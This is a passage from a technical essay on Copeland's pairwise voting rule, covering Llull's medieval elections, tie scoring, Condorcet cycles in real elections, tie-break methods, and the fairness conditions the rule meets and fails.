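The half-point version gives the same ranking as wins minus losses. If an option has W wins, T ties and L losses against its m − 1 rivals, its half-point score is W + T/2, which equals (W − L + m − 1)/2. Giving nothing for a tie ranks options by most wins, while giving a full point ranks them by fewest losses.

All the versions agree when no contest is tied. The table compares two options that each face four rivals, to show how the versions can disagree when there are ties.

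| Version | Points for win, tie, loss | Two wins, two losses | One win, three ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins less losses | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half points | 1, ½, 0 | 2 | 2½ |
| Wins only | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Llull's version | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 4 |

Llull's version can also produce a tie for first place where half points produce a single winner. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) gives a case with three candidates, and two voters are enough to produce such a tie. If one voter ranks the candidates a-c-b and the other b-a-c, candidate a ties with b and beats c, while b ties with both rivals. Under Llull's scoring, a and b each have 2 points. With half points, a has 1½ and b has 1.

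The value of a tie also affects how hard it is to rig an election. Suppose an organiser can add any number of extra candidates from a pool to make a favourite win. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that a computer can efficiently tell whether this is possible when a tie is worth 0 or 1. With half points the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case efficiently. I would not choose a voting rule for this reason, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in most real cases, and the difficulty largely disappears when there are few candidates.

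### The rule in sport

Copeland's rule treats an election as a round-robin tournament, in which every player meets every other. According to *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (2016), awarding victory to whoever wins the most games is by far the most common rule for such tournaments. Sports organisers had to decide how many points to give for a tie long before 1951. The English Football League considered counting only wins when it began in 1888, but chose two points for a win and one for a draw, which is equivalent to the half-point version of Copeland's rule. Faliszewski and colleagues give the group stage of the football World Cup as another example. Its teams now earn three points for a win and one for a draw, so a tie is worth a third of a win.

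The mathematician Ernst Zermelo defined a probabilistic method related to Copeland's rule in 1929. It can rank competitors even when some contests have not taken place.

The comparison with sport makes the rule easy to explain, but two players in a tournament can agree to fix their match, while candidates in an election cannot because the voters decide the result. Suppose 21 players have won ten games each and a lottery decides the title. Any two of them have a combined chance of 2 in 21. If the winner of their match had lost on purpose, the other player would have eleven wins and take the title outright. The 2016 paper proves that some pair can gain almost this much under any version of "most wins", however it breaks ties.

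### Llull's elections

Llull (c. 1232–1315) was a Catalan mystic and missionary who wrote three works on electoral systems. Hägele and Pukelsheim (2001) translate them in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems* and show that the count of pairwise wins appears in the two earlier ones. Many accounts say that he invented Copeland's rule in 1299, but his text from that year is about a different method.

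The clearest description is in *Artifitium electionis personarum*, which Llull wrote before 1283 for church communities electing a prelate. In his example, 16 people are both the voters and the candidates, which makes 120 pairs. The two members of each pair leave the room, and the other 14 vote on which of the two is worthier. Someone puts a dot beside the winner's letter on a chart, or beside both letters if the vote is tied. Whoever has the most dots is elected. If several people tie for the most dots, the others vote again between them, and if that fails they draw lots. Hägele and Pukelsheim estimate that the whole election would have taken between 10 and 20 hours.

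Llull's method values ties differently from Copeland's rule, and its electorate changes from one contest to the next because candidates don't vote in their own contests. Llull's voters also judge each pair separately instead of submitting a ranking, so one person may prefer c to d, d to e, and e to c, as Faliszewski and colleagues point out. The dots can still be counted, but there is no profile of orderings in Arrow's sense.

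Llull also had a different purpose. He wanted to discover which candidate was best in the eyes of God, and made the voters swear to choose on merit. Hägele and Pukelsheim compare each contest to a judicial duel, in which the victor was considered right however hard the fight had been. That would explain why a narrow win earns the same single dot as a unanimous one.

The novel *Blaquerna*, from about 1283, contains a shorter version. Twenty nuns choose seven electors, who add two more candidates and compare all nine in 36 pairwise contests. They are told to elect whoever has "the most votes in the most cells" of the chart. This wording is ambiguous, but Hägele and Pukelsheim argue that it means whoever wins the most contests. The winner is Natana, the nun who had explained the method.

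Llull's *De arte eleccionis* (1299) describes a knock-out election. Two candidates are compared, the loser drops out, and the winner faces the next candidate. Nine candidates need only eight contests, but the result can depend on the order in which they enter. If three candidates form a majority cycle, the last to enter always wins, much as the agenda determined the outcome in the legislature choosing between x, y and z.

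Nicholas of Cusa, the fifteenth-century German churchman also called Cusanus, is a weak link between Llull and later voting theory. He very probably made the surviving copy of the 1299 text on a visit to Paris in 1428, but that text contains the knock-out, not the count of wins. The method he proposed for electing a king in *De concordantia catholica*, which Hägele and Pukelsheim date to 1433–34, was essentially Borda's. According to a note in a 1959 edition, he took it from Llull, but Hägele and Pukelsheim conclude in their study of his electoral systems that he was right to claim it as his own.

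Grossi credits both Llull and Copeland with the rule and dates Llull's version to 1275. Copeland probably did not know the *Artifitium*, since a scholar first announced the discovery of its manuscript in 1959, eight years after the Michigan seminar.

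## Condorcet winners, and what the rule does when there is none

Llull's dots and Copeland's scores both put a Condorcet winner alone in first place. With m options, its Copeland score is m − 1, the maximum. Every other option loses to it and can beat at most the remaining m − 2, so it scores at most (m − 2) − 1 = m − 3. The Condorcet winner therefore leads by at least two points. Conversely, any option that scores m − 1 is a Condorcet winner, because it must have beaten every other option.

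Alaska's special election for Congress in August 2022 had a Condorcet winner who lost. According to rounded figures in *Condorcet Voting* (Foley and Maskin, 2025), 41% of voters ranked the Democrat Mary Peltola first, 31% the Republican Sarah Palin, and 28% the more moderate Republican Nick Begich. Begich nevertheless beat Palin head-to-head by 53.5% to 33.5% and Peltola by 46% to 43%; the remaining voters ranked neither candidate in the pair. Under Copeland's rule, Begich would have scored 2, Peltola 0 and Palin −2. Alaska used instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and moves those ballots to their next choice. Begich was eliminated first, and Peltola then beat Palin.

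Defenders of Borda's method argue that a Condorcet winner should not always win, because a narrow majority may care less about the result than the minority it outvotes. Anyone who accepts the Condorcet criterion will have no objection to how Copeland's rule handles a case like Alaska's.

When contests can tie, Copeland's rule may not elect an unbeaten option. Suppose c beats a, b and d but loses to y, while y draws with a, b and d. Then c scores 3 − 1 = 2 and y scores 1, so c wins. On the looser definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which allows draws, y is a Condorcet winner. Llull's version of the rule does elect y, because it gives a full point for a draw, so an unbeaten option always gets the maximum possible score.

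### The Smith set

When there is no Condorcet winner, a group of options may still beat all the others. The *Smith set*, named after John H. Smith, who described it in 1973, is the smallest group whose members all beat every option outside it. At least one group always qualifies, since the group of all options has no outsiders to beat. The smallest is unique because if groups G and H both qualified and neither contained the other, some option x would belong only to G and some option y only to H, and x and y would each have to beat the other, which is impossible.

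Copeland winners always belong to the Smith set. Suppose the set has k members, leaving m − k options outside. A member beats all the outsiders and at worst loses to the other k − 1 members, so it scores at least (m − k) − (k − 1) = m − 2k + 1. An outsider loses to all k members and at best beats every other outsider, so it scores at most (m − k − 1) − k = m − 2k − 1. Every member therefore ranks above every outsider. If k is 1, the Smith set contains only the Condorcet winner, and the two bounds become m − 1 and m − 3 again.

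*BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) gives the margins for a 2021 Minneapolis city council election. Cam Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15, and Arab beat Gordon by 225. All three beat the other two candidates by more than 2,000. The Smith set is Gordon, Worlobah and Arab, each with a Copeland score of 2. The other two candidates score −2 and −4.

Membership in the Smith set can depend on a single vote. *Minimax Is the Best Electoral System After All* (Darlington, 2016) gives an example with 605 voters and four candidates. A, B and C beat one another in a cycle by margins of about 200, and D loses to each of them by one vote. D is therefore outside the Smith set and comes last under Copeland's rule, with a score of −3. If one voter moved D from last place to first, D would become the Condorcet winner, with a score of 3. Darlington thinks D is the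 obvious choice even without that change, but a rule that picks its winners from the Smith set can never elect a candidate who lost every contest.

### One intermediate step

If no contest is tied, a Copeland winner c that loses to some option y must beat another option that beats y. Otherwise, y would beat everything that c beats, as well as c itself. This would give y more wins than c, so c could not be a Copeland winner.

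One option *covers* another if it beats that option and everything that option beats (Holliday 2025, *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*). Fishburn (1977) and Miller (1980) proposed choosing only from options that nothing covers. Copeland winners always qualify when there are no tied contests, because a covered option has fewer wins than the option that covers it.

This is a stricter test than belonging to the Smith set. Suppose two voters rank four options A-B-C-D, two rank them B-C-D-A, and one ranks them D-A-B-C. The contests come out as follows:

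| Option | Beats | Loses to | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B (3–2), C (3–2) | D (2–3) | 1 |
| B | C (5–0), D (4–1) | A (2–3) | 1 |
| C | D (4–1) | A (2–3), B (0–5) | −1 |
| D | A (3–2) | B (1–4), C (1–4) | −1 |

All five voters prefer B to C, yet C is in the Smith set, because C beats D, D beats A, and A beats B. Copeland's rule cannot elect C, because B covers C, meaning that B beats both C and every candidate C beats.

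### Ties that more voters do not remove

In the five-voter example, A and B tie for first place with two wins each. They would still tie if 500 voters held the same orderings in the same proportions. The closest contests would then be 300–200, so at least 50 people would have to change their rankings before any Copeland score changed, whereas one extra ballot can break most ties in large elections.

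In a cycle among three options, all three share first place because each has one win and one loss. With four options, at least two share first place whenever there is no Condorcet winner and no contest is tied. Four options have six contests and therefore six wins to share. Without a Condorcet winner, no option has three wins. If only one option had two, the total could be at most 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5. At least two options must therefore have two wins each, which puts them in joint first place.

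If no contests are tied, five is the smallest number of options for which Copeland's rule can produce a single winner that isn't a Condorcet winner. The ten wins can divide as 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, so the option with three wins comes first despite losing one contest.

Some of these ties are justified. If equal numbers of people rank three options x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, a tie is the right answer, because nothing distinguishes the options except their names. A tie is harder to defend in Minneapolis, where Arab lost by 15 votes and Gordon by 225.

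### How often majorities cycle

David McGarvey proved in 1953 that any pattern of majority results can arise from some profile. For each pair in which x should beat y, his construction adds two voters. One ranks x first, y second and the rest in any order, while the other ranks the rest in the reverse order, followed by x and then y. The two voters both prefer x to y and cancel out on every other pair. Any kind of cycle can therefore occur, and how often cycles occur depends on people's preferences.

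Theorists have two standard models of elections with three options:

- The *impartial culture* has each voter independently pick one of the six strict orderings at random. With three voters, 12 of the 216 possible profiles are cycles, or 5.6%. As the number of voters grows, the probability approaches about 8.8%.
- The *impartial anonymous culture* treats every way of dividing the voters among the six orderings as equally likely. In a large electorate, the probability of a cycle is then 1 in 16, or 6.25%.

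Cycles become more common as the number of options increases. Darlington gave 75 simulated voters random ratings of the candidates and found no Condorcet winner in 2,595 of 10,000 trials with five candidates and in 8,082 with 40 candidates.

Real electorates are less random than the impartial culture. In that model, a large electorate splits almost evenly between the orderings, so every contest is close and small accidents can produce a cycle. Tideman and Plassmann (2012), in *Modeling the outcomes of vote-casting in actual elections*, compared 12 models with data from hundreds of elections. According to Darlington, they found that only one fitted well, a spatial model in which each voter prefers the candidate closer to their own position. They found cycles in the data but attributed them wholly or largely to small numbers of voters, and concluded that cycles may occur very rarely, if at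 all, in large electorates.

Later counts support this conclusion. Todd and Volić checked four collections of ranked ballots:

| Collection | Elections | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian states and mayors | 328 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 (26%) |

The American figure includes elections in which a majority of voters ranked one candidate first, which guarantees a Condorcet winner. Foley and Maskin report that of 185 American elections without such a majority between 2002 and 2022, all but two had a Condorcet winner. They also mention one Australian election without a Condorcet winner, a mayoral race in New South Wales that does not appear in Todd and Volić's count.

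The two American exceptions are the Minneapolis election and a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) suggests that the Minneapolis cycle might not have occurred if voters had been able to rank all five candidates.

Online polls have far fewer voters than public elections. The polls with a Condorcet winner had 33 ballots and nine options on average. Ties between pairs of options are common in such small polls, so a poll may lack a Condorcet winner without having a cycle. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from cycles in a collection that includes sports results and rankings of cities. A Condorcet winner existed in 86% of all its elections, but in only 37% of the city rankings. Another 28% of the city rankings had an option that tied at least one other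 and lost to none.

A city electing a mayor by Copeland's rule could thus expect to go decades without a cycle, but a small committee with a long list of options should decide in advance what to do if one occurs. As Foley and Maskin point out, however, none of the elections they cite used a Condorcet method, and using one might change how people vote and who decides to stand.

### How often the rule finds a single winner

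Darlington also tested how often Copeland's rule produces a tie when there is no Condorcet winner. He again gave 75 voters random ratings, and for each number of candidates from three to ten, he generated trials until 10,000 had no Condorcet winner. Because 75 is odd, no contest between two candidates could be tied.

| Candidates | Ties for first place | Single winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10,000 | 0% |
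| 4 | 10,000 | 0% |
| 5 | 8,656 | 13.4% |
| 6 | 7,565 | 24.4% |
| 7 | 6,650 | 33.5% |
| 8 | 5,966 | 40.3% |
| 9 | 5,490 | 45.1% |
| 10 | 5,041 | 49.6% |

These percentages depend on how the simulation produces majority results. *On Round-Robin Tournaments with a Unique Maximum Score* (Malinovsky and Moon, 2022) studies tournaments in which a coin flip decides each contest. With five players, 600 of the 1,024 possible tournaments have a single top scorer, and in 320 of these that player beats everyone. The other 704 tournaments have no undefeated player, and 280 of them, or 40%, have a single top scorer. This is three times Darlington's figure, probably because election contests are not independent of one another. A candidate whom voters generally like tends to win most contests, so cycles usually involve a few leading candidates who all beat the rest and tie for the top score.

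Malinovsky and Moon proved that in the coin-flip model the probability of a single top scorer approaches 1 as the number of players grows. It rises slowly, and in their simulations it was about 0.61 with ten players, 0.78 with a hundred and 0.90 with a thousand. Adding options therefore makes these ties less likely, but it isn't a practical way to avoid them.

Actual cycles look more like those in Darlington's simulation. Minneapolis and Oakland both produced three-way ties, as did a 2022 council election in Aberdeenshire, Scotland, where three of the eight candidates each beat the other five and formed a cycle among themselves. Darlington objects that when there is no Condorcet winner, any tie-break added to Copeland's rule would be used so often that it would amount to a different method. With three candidates he is clearly right, since the tie-break decides every election that lacks a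 Condorcet winner.

### Four ways to choose

In the Oakland election, all three candidates have a Copeland score of 0, so the winner depends on the choice of tie-break. The table uses Todd and Volić's margins.

| Candidate | Win | Loss | Win less loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mike Hutchinson | Resnick, by 299 | Manigo, by 46 | 253 |
| Nick Resnick | Manigo, by 557 | Hutchinson, by 299 | 258 |
| Pecolia Manigo | Hutchinson, by 46 | Resnick, by 557 | −511 |

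The economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin suggested in 2004 that the tied option with the highest Borda score should win. Adding up each option's margins, Luce and Raiffa's second index, v(x), gives the same result. With this tie-break, Resnick would win in Oakland by 258 to 253. *Tournament Elections with Round-Robin Primaries* (2021) defends a similar tie-break by comparing it to point differences in sport.

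The Borda tie-break can make the winner depend on options that have already lost. In the five-voter example, B beats A by 11 Borda points to 8 because of its large victories over C and D, which had already lost. If C and D are deleted before counting, A wins by 3 to 2.

Holliday's method elects the option with the most wins or, if several tie, the one with the smallest loss. In Oakland it elects Hutchinson, whose loss, by 46 votes, was the smallest. He also won the actual election, which used instant-runoff voting, although officials first declared Resnick the winner because of a counting error. In Minneapolis Holliday's method would elect Arab, whereas instant-runoff voting elected Worlobah. Holliday's method doesn't break the tie in the five-voter example, where A and B each lost once, by one vote, but losses of equal size are rare in large electorates.

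Holliday proved that, for up to four options and with no two margins equal, only this method satisfies five principles among rules that depend solely on margins:

- If x could become a Condorcet winner by improving one margin by n, and y could not do so even by improving all its margins by n, then y does not win.
- Changing the margin between two options cannot transfer victory from a third option to a fourth.
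- A winner still wins if one of its victories grows by n and so does one of a rival's victories over somebody else.
- An option does not win if another option beats it and also beats everything it beats by at least as much.
- There is a single winner.

Copeland's rule violates only the last principle. Minimax, which elects the option whose worst loss is smallest, violates only the fourth, which Holliday considers the least compelling. The theorem is a good guide to what the method achieves, but someone who cares more about avoiding large losses than about winning more matchups has no reason to accept the fourth principle.

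With five options, each can win two contests and lose two. Suppose A lost by 6 and 2, B lost by 4 and 4, and every other option lost by more. B's worst loss is smaller than A's, but Holliday's method elects A because reversing its narrow loss would give it more wins than any other option. Holliday extends the theorem to five options by changing the first principle to refer to this kind of closeness to having the most wins, and by adding a condition against spoilers.

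**Rules that use margins throughout.** Instead of counting wins first and consulting margins only to break ties, a rule can use margins from the start:

- *Ranked pairs* goes through the majority victories from largest to smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept.
- *Schulze's method* compares chains of victories. A chain is as strong as its smallest margin, and x ranks above y if the strongest chain from x to y is stronger than any chain from y to x.
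- *Split Cycle* discards the victory with the smallest margin in each cycle, and every option without a remaining defeat wins. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2022), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle*, showed that it is the only rule satisfying a set of eight conditions, including a weakened form of independence.

In a three-option cycle, all three rules set aside the narrowest victory. In Oakland this is Manigo's win over Hutchinson, so Hutchinson comes first, Resnick second and Manigo third. With more options, margin rules can give different results from one another and from Copeland's rule. Suppose A has lost one contest by 6 votes, while B has lost two, by 4 and 2. Copeland's rule favours A, which needs to reverse only one result to become a Condorcet winner. Minimax favours B, which needs only five new supporters to win every contest, while A needs seven.

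These disagreements seem to matter little in public elections. Todd and Volić compared Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's method in 16 real elections without a Condorcet winner. The three methods chose the same candidate in 14 of them, and the other two elections involved ties. They list Worlobah as the winner in Minneapolis, which is puzzling because Arab had the smallest loss by their own margins.

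These rules all elect a Condorcet winner when there is one. With four or more options, any rule that does this is also subject to the no-show paradox, in which a voter can get a better result by not voting.

**A maximal lottery.** A group can also choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the margins. Let m(x,y) be the margin of x over y, which is negative if x loses. A *maximal lottery* gives each option x a probability p(x) such that, for every option y, the sum of p(x) × m(x,y) over all x is at least zero. This means that no option or other lottery beats it on average.

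A maximal lottery is like the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors. In the corresponding game, two players each name an option, and the player whose option loses the majority vote pays the other the margin of the vote. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some random strategy at least breaks even on average against any opponent, and such a strategy is a maximal lottery. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery must choose it with certainty, since any other strategy would lose to it on average. In a symmetric three-option cycle, each option has a probability of one third.

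When the margins in a three-option cycle differ, each option's chance of being chosen is proportional to the margin between the other two. In Oakland, Hutchinson would have a 62% chance, Manigo 33% and Resnick 5%. Resnick, who wins under the Borda tie-break, has the smallest chance because he loses by 299 votes to Hutchinson, the most likely choice. Manigo has a much better chance, despite suffering the largest defeat, because only she beats Hutchinson. Voters might accept these odds if they faced the same choice many times, but it would be harder to explain why a random draw had given a school board seat to Manigo, who lost to Resnick by 557 votes.

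## Which fairness conditions the rule meets and which it fails

Copeland's rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except independence, and the proofs take only a few lines. It does less well on several conditions that Arrow did not consider.

### Conditions it meets

Copeland's rule satisfies anonymity because majority contests depend only on how many voters prefer each option, so exchanging two people's ballots changes no result. For the same reason, nobody can be a dictator. The rule satisfies neutrality because renaming the options only moves the scores to the new names. Merlin (2003), in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*, lists a further democratic requirement, *homogeneity*, under which the outcome should stay the same if k voters with the same ranking replace each voter. Copeland's rule meets it because every margin is multiplied by k, so no contest's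 result changes.

Copeland's rule meets the Pareto condition, which requires it to rank x above y whenever everyone does. If everyone ranks x above y, then for any third option z, everyone who ranks y above z also ranks x above z, and everyone who ranks z above x also ranks z above y. So x beats every third option that y beats, and beats or draws with every one that y draws with. Option x also beats y, which adds a point to x's score and takes one from y's, so x finishes at least two points ahead.

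Copeland's rule satisfies monotonicity, which requires that moving an option up some ballots, and changing nothing else, never harms it. If voters move x up, x can only gain votes in its own contests, and the contests between its rivals do not change. So x's score cannot fall, and no rival's score can rise.

May's theorem uses a stronger condition, positive responsiveness. In the version Grossi gives for many options, an option tied for first place must win alone as soon as one voter moves it up. Copeland's rule fails this condition. If 300 voters split equally between x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, each option beats one other by 100 votes and loses to the other by 100, so all three tie. Changing one ballot does not break the tie.

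### Clones

*Clones* are options that every voter ranks next to one another, with nothing else in between. Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987 that adding clones of an option should not affect whether any other option wins. Copeland's rule violates this condition. Start with the usual cycle, A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, in which all three options tie. Then replace B with three versions of itself:

- Voter 1: A-B1-B2-B3-C
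- Voter 2: B2-B3-B1-C-A
- Voter 3: C-A-B3-B1-B2

The three versions form a small cycle of their own, and each has the same results against A and C that B had.

| Option | Beats | Wins | Wins less losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B1, B2, B3 | 3 | 2 |
| B1 | B2, C | 2 | 0 |
| B2 | B3, C | 2 | 0 |
| B3 | B1, C | 2 | 0 |
| C | A | 1 | −2 |

A now wins alone, although no voter has changed how they rank A, B and C. Each extra copy of B adds a win for every candidate that beats B and a loss for every candidate that B beats. A's supporters therefore have an incentive to nominate more candidates like B.

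Cloning an option can also help that option. In the earlier five-voter example, A and B tied for first place with a score of 1 each, and A had beaten B. Suppose A's party nominates a clone that every voter ranks just below A. A beats the clone and rises to 2, while B loses to the clone and falls to 0, so A wins outright.

None of this can happen when there is a Condorcet winner. Copies of its rivals lose to it just as the rivals do. If somebody copies the Condorcet winner, each copy beats everything outside the group, so one of the copies wins. The problem is therefore small in public elections, where cycles are rare. It is more serious for a committee with a long list of similar proposals, or wherever near-duplicates are very easy to produce, as with an AI system's responses.

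### Voters who should have stayed at home

*Participation* requires that a voter never gets a worse result by voting than by staying away. Five voters are enough for Copeland's rule to violate it. Suppose four people have voted:

- One voter: A-B-D-C
- Two voters: C-A-B-D
- One voter: B-D-C-A

A beats B and D but loses to C, so it scores 1. C beats A and draws with B and D, so it also scores 1. B scores 0 and D scores −2, so A and C tie for first place. Suppose a fifth voter joins with the ranking A-C-B-D. This ballot breaks both of C's draws in C's favour, and C still beats A by 3 to 2. C is now the Condorcet winner and wins alone, so A loses its share of first place because a voter who ranks it first took part.

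Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet-consistent rule (one that always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one) that returns a single winner violates participation when there are at least four options and 25 voters. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, showed that the minimum number of voters is 12. They translated the problem into a large logical formula, had a computer search it for a contradiction, and extracted a proof short enough to check by hand.

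The proof relies on two consequences of participation. If the current winner is a new voter's first choice, it must still win after that voter joins. If the current winner is an existing voter's last choice, it must still win after that voter leaves, since otherwise the voter would have done better to stay away. The proof starts with ten voters: two with A-B-D-C, two with D-C-A-B, three with B-D-C-A and three with C-A-B-D. Swapping A with D and B with C leaves this list unchanged, so it is enough to consider the case where A or B wins. Two voters with A-B-C-D then join. The winner must still be A or B, since otherwise the new voters would have done better to stay away.

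- **If A wins,** remove two B-D-C-A voters, who rank A last, and add an A-C-D-B voter, who ranks A first. A should still win, but C now beats every other option by 6 to 5.
- **If B wins,** remove a D-C-A-B voter, who ranks B last, and then two C-A-B-D voters. The winner must now be B or D. If it is B, adding two B-A-D-C voters should keep B in first place, but it makes A the Condorcet winner. If it is D, removing an A-B-C-D voter and adding three D-C-B-A voters should keep D in first place, but it makes B the Condorcet winner.

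Every case ends in a contradiction, and no step involves more than 12 voters. With 11 or fewer voters and four options, some Condorcet-consistent rule does satisfy participation. The computer produced one as a table with 1,204,215 rows, one for each possible pattern of margins. The rule chooses a Minimax winner in 99.8% of these patterns. It is hard to imagine a committee adopting this rule, because it can be stated only as a 28-megabyte table.

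Allowing ties only raises the number of voters at which the problem first appears. Brandt and colleagues show that this number is 17 if people judge a tie by the best option in it, and 14 if they judge it by the worst. If the rule chooses at random, and voting must never reduce a person's expected utility for any utilities consistent with their ranking, the number is 12 again.

The five-voter example is worse than Moulin's theorem makes unavoidable, because the newcomer harmed their own favourite. Minimax never does this. A new voter who ranks x first improves all of x's margins by one, and no rival's worst margin can improve by more than that. According to Brandt and colleagues, the economist Joaquín Pérez studied a weaker form of participation and found that, of the common Condorcet-consistent rules, only Minimax and Young's rule satisfied it. (Young's rule elects the option that would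 become a Condorcet winner after the removal of the fewest voters.)

### Two districts and their union

Copeland's rule fails *reinforcement*, which requires that if two districts have some winners in common, exactly those options win when the districts pool their ballots. Suppose the first district has six voters, two for each of A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. All three options tie. The second district has two voters with A-C-B and one with C-A-B, so A is its Condorcet winner and the only option that wins in both districts. But when the nine ballots are pooled, C beats both A and B by 5 to 4, so C wins.

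This example applies to every Condorcet-consistent rule that treats voters alike and options alike. Such a rule must declare a three-way tie in the symmetrical first district, elect A in the second, and elect C when the two are combined. The problem can also arise without ties. In one example with five candidates, groups of 14 and 13 voters each elect A outright under Copeland's rule, although C is the Condorcet winner among all 27.

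H. Peyton Young showed in the 1970s that, among rules that treat voters and options equally, essentially only scoring rules satisfy reinforcement. A *scoring rule* gives an option a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot, as plurality voting and Borda's method do. The points from two districts add up, so an option that leads in both must lead overall.

Reinforcement is less compelling than it first appears, because it relies only on each district's list of winners, as if that list contained everything worth knowing about the district. In the first district, four of the six voters prefer C to A, but the tie doesn't reflect this. Those votes affect the result again when the districts merge, and it isn't clear why they shouldn't.

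*Kemeny's rule*, a Condorcet-consistent method, does satisfy a version of reinforcement for whole rankings. It chooses the ranking that agrees with the largest number of individual pairwise preferences. If two districts produce the same ranking under this rule, so does their union. Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no other Condorcet method has this property, so Copeland's rule fails this version too.

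In *Copeland Method II* (1997), Merlin and Saari used a geometric representation of profiles to characterise all the ways the rule can reward manipulation or violate reinforcement, and identified the profiles where this happens. In an earlier paper they had done the same for rankings that change as candidates enter or leave. In Luce and Raiffa's example with w, for instance, x ranks above z when all four options are available, but z beats x if y and w withdraw.

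The table sets Copeland's rule beside three alternatives. All four violate independence of irrelevant alternatives.

| Condition | Copeland | Minimax | Ranked pairs | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always elects a Condorcet winner | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independence of clones | No | No | Yes | No |
| New voters never hurt their favourite | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Participation | No | No | No | Yes |
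| Reinforcement for winners | No | No | No | Yes |

Any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner must violate participation and reinforcement. Problems with clones and harm to favourites are avoidable, but ranked pairs avoids only the first and Minimax only the second. Copeland's rule shares each of its failures in the table with at least one other rule. It differs from the other two Condorcet rules in how often it ties even when no two margins are equal.

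Borda's method has its own drawback. Suppose three voters rank x-y-z and two rank y-z-x. Borda's method elects y by 7 points to 6, although a majority prefers x to y. If every voter moves x and y to the top of their ballot, keeping the two in the same order, x wins by 8 to 7. If they move x and z to the top instead, x wins by the same score. So x wins both head-to-head tests but loses the election. Yonta Mekuko, Moyouwou and colleagues (2021), in *An axiomatic derivation of Condorcet-consistent social decision rules*, call the condition that forbids this *top consistency*. They prove that every Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies it and that, unless there are exactly three voters, every scoring rule violates it.

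### What singles the rule out

A list of passes and failures doesn't explain why anyone should choose this rule over another with a similar list. An *axiomatic characterization* goes further, by proving that a rule is the only one to satisfy certain conditions. As Merlin points out, Arrow's theorem is itself a characterization, though of dictatorship. Copeland offered none for his own rule. Ariel Rubinstein supplied the first in 1980, for tournaments in which every contest has a winner. He showed that ranking by number of wins is the only method with three properties:

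- **Neutrality.** Exchanging two options' names exchanges their places in the ranking.
- **Positive responsiveness to wins.** If x ranks level with y or above it, and x then turns a defeat into a victory, x ranks strictly above y.
- **Independence of other contests.** The ranking of x and y does not depend on who wins a contest between two other options.

Rubinstein's last condition, as Holliday explains, is a weakened form of Arrow's independence. Arrow's condition lets the ranking of x and y depend only on the contest between them, while Rubinstein's also lets it depend on their results against the other alternatives. This is why moving w could separate x from y in Luce and Raiffa's example.

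Rubinstein's condition is still a substantial demand, because it rules out giving extra credit for beating a strong opponent. Whether z is strong depends on how z did against others, and the condition doesn't allow those results to affect the ranking of x and y. Anyone who thinks beating a strong opponent should count for more than beating a weak one has a reason to reject the condition. One natural way to adjust for strength is Zermelo's method of 1929, which estimates each competitor's strength by choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. But Sanver and Selçuk (2010), in *A characterization of the Copeland solution*, report a 1968 proof by the mathematician John Moon that, in a complete round-robin, this method produces the same ranking as Copeland's rule.

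Dominique Henriet extended Rubinstein's result in 1985 to cases where contests can tie, and also characterised the version of the rule that only picks winners. Henriet's distinctive axiom is that reversing a cycle does not change the outcome. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has one win and one loss within the cycle, and reversing all three results leaves those counts the same. Sanver and Selçuk observe that the earlier characterisations all draw on this property.

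Leaving aside the details of tied contests, the cycle axiom, neutrality and responsiveness together lead to Copeland's ranking. Suppose each option has the same score in two sets of results. Across the contests whose results differ, each option must gain as many wins as it loses. These contests therefore form cycles, and reversing the cycles turns one set of results into the other. By the cycle axiom, both sets must lead to the same ranking, so the ranking can depend only on the scores.

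If two options have equal scores, exchanging their names changes no scores, so the ranking stays the same. Neutrality also requires the two options to trade places, so they must tie. An option with a higher score must rank higher. If y had a lower score than x but did not rank below it, improving y's results until the scores matched would put y strictly above x by responsiveness, even though options with equal scores must tie.

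The argument from these seemingly harmless axioms starts from a list of winners and losers that omits the margins. *Ranking methods based on valued preference relations* (1993) applies close relatives of the same three axioms to comparisons that include the size of each win or loss. The only method that satisfies them adds up how far each option is ahead or behind across all its contests. Applied to majority margins, this method gives Luce and Raiffa's second index, v(x), which ranks options as Borda's method does. So someone who accepts neutrality, responsiveness and the cycle axiom still has to choose between Copeland and Borda by deciding whether the size of a majority should count.

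Sanver and Selçuk count the steps an option needs to beat each rival. It needs one step if it beats the rival directly, and two if it instead beats another option that beats the rival. When no contest is tied, a Copeland winner needs at most two steps for any rival, by the earlier argument about intermediate steps. With m options and w wins, its total is w + 2(m − 1 − w), or 2(m − 1) − w, so the options with the most wins have the smallest total. Christian Klamler showed in 2005 that a Copeland winner is also the option closest to being a Condorcet winner, if distance is the number of contests whose results would have to change.

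### Voters who misreport their preferences

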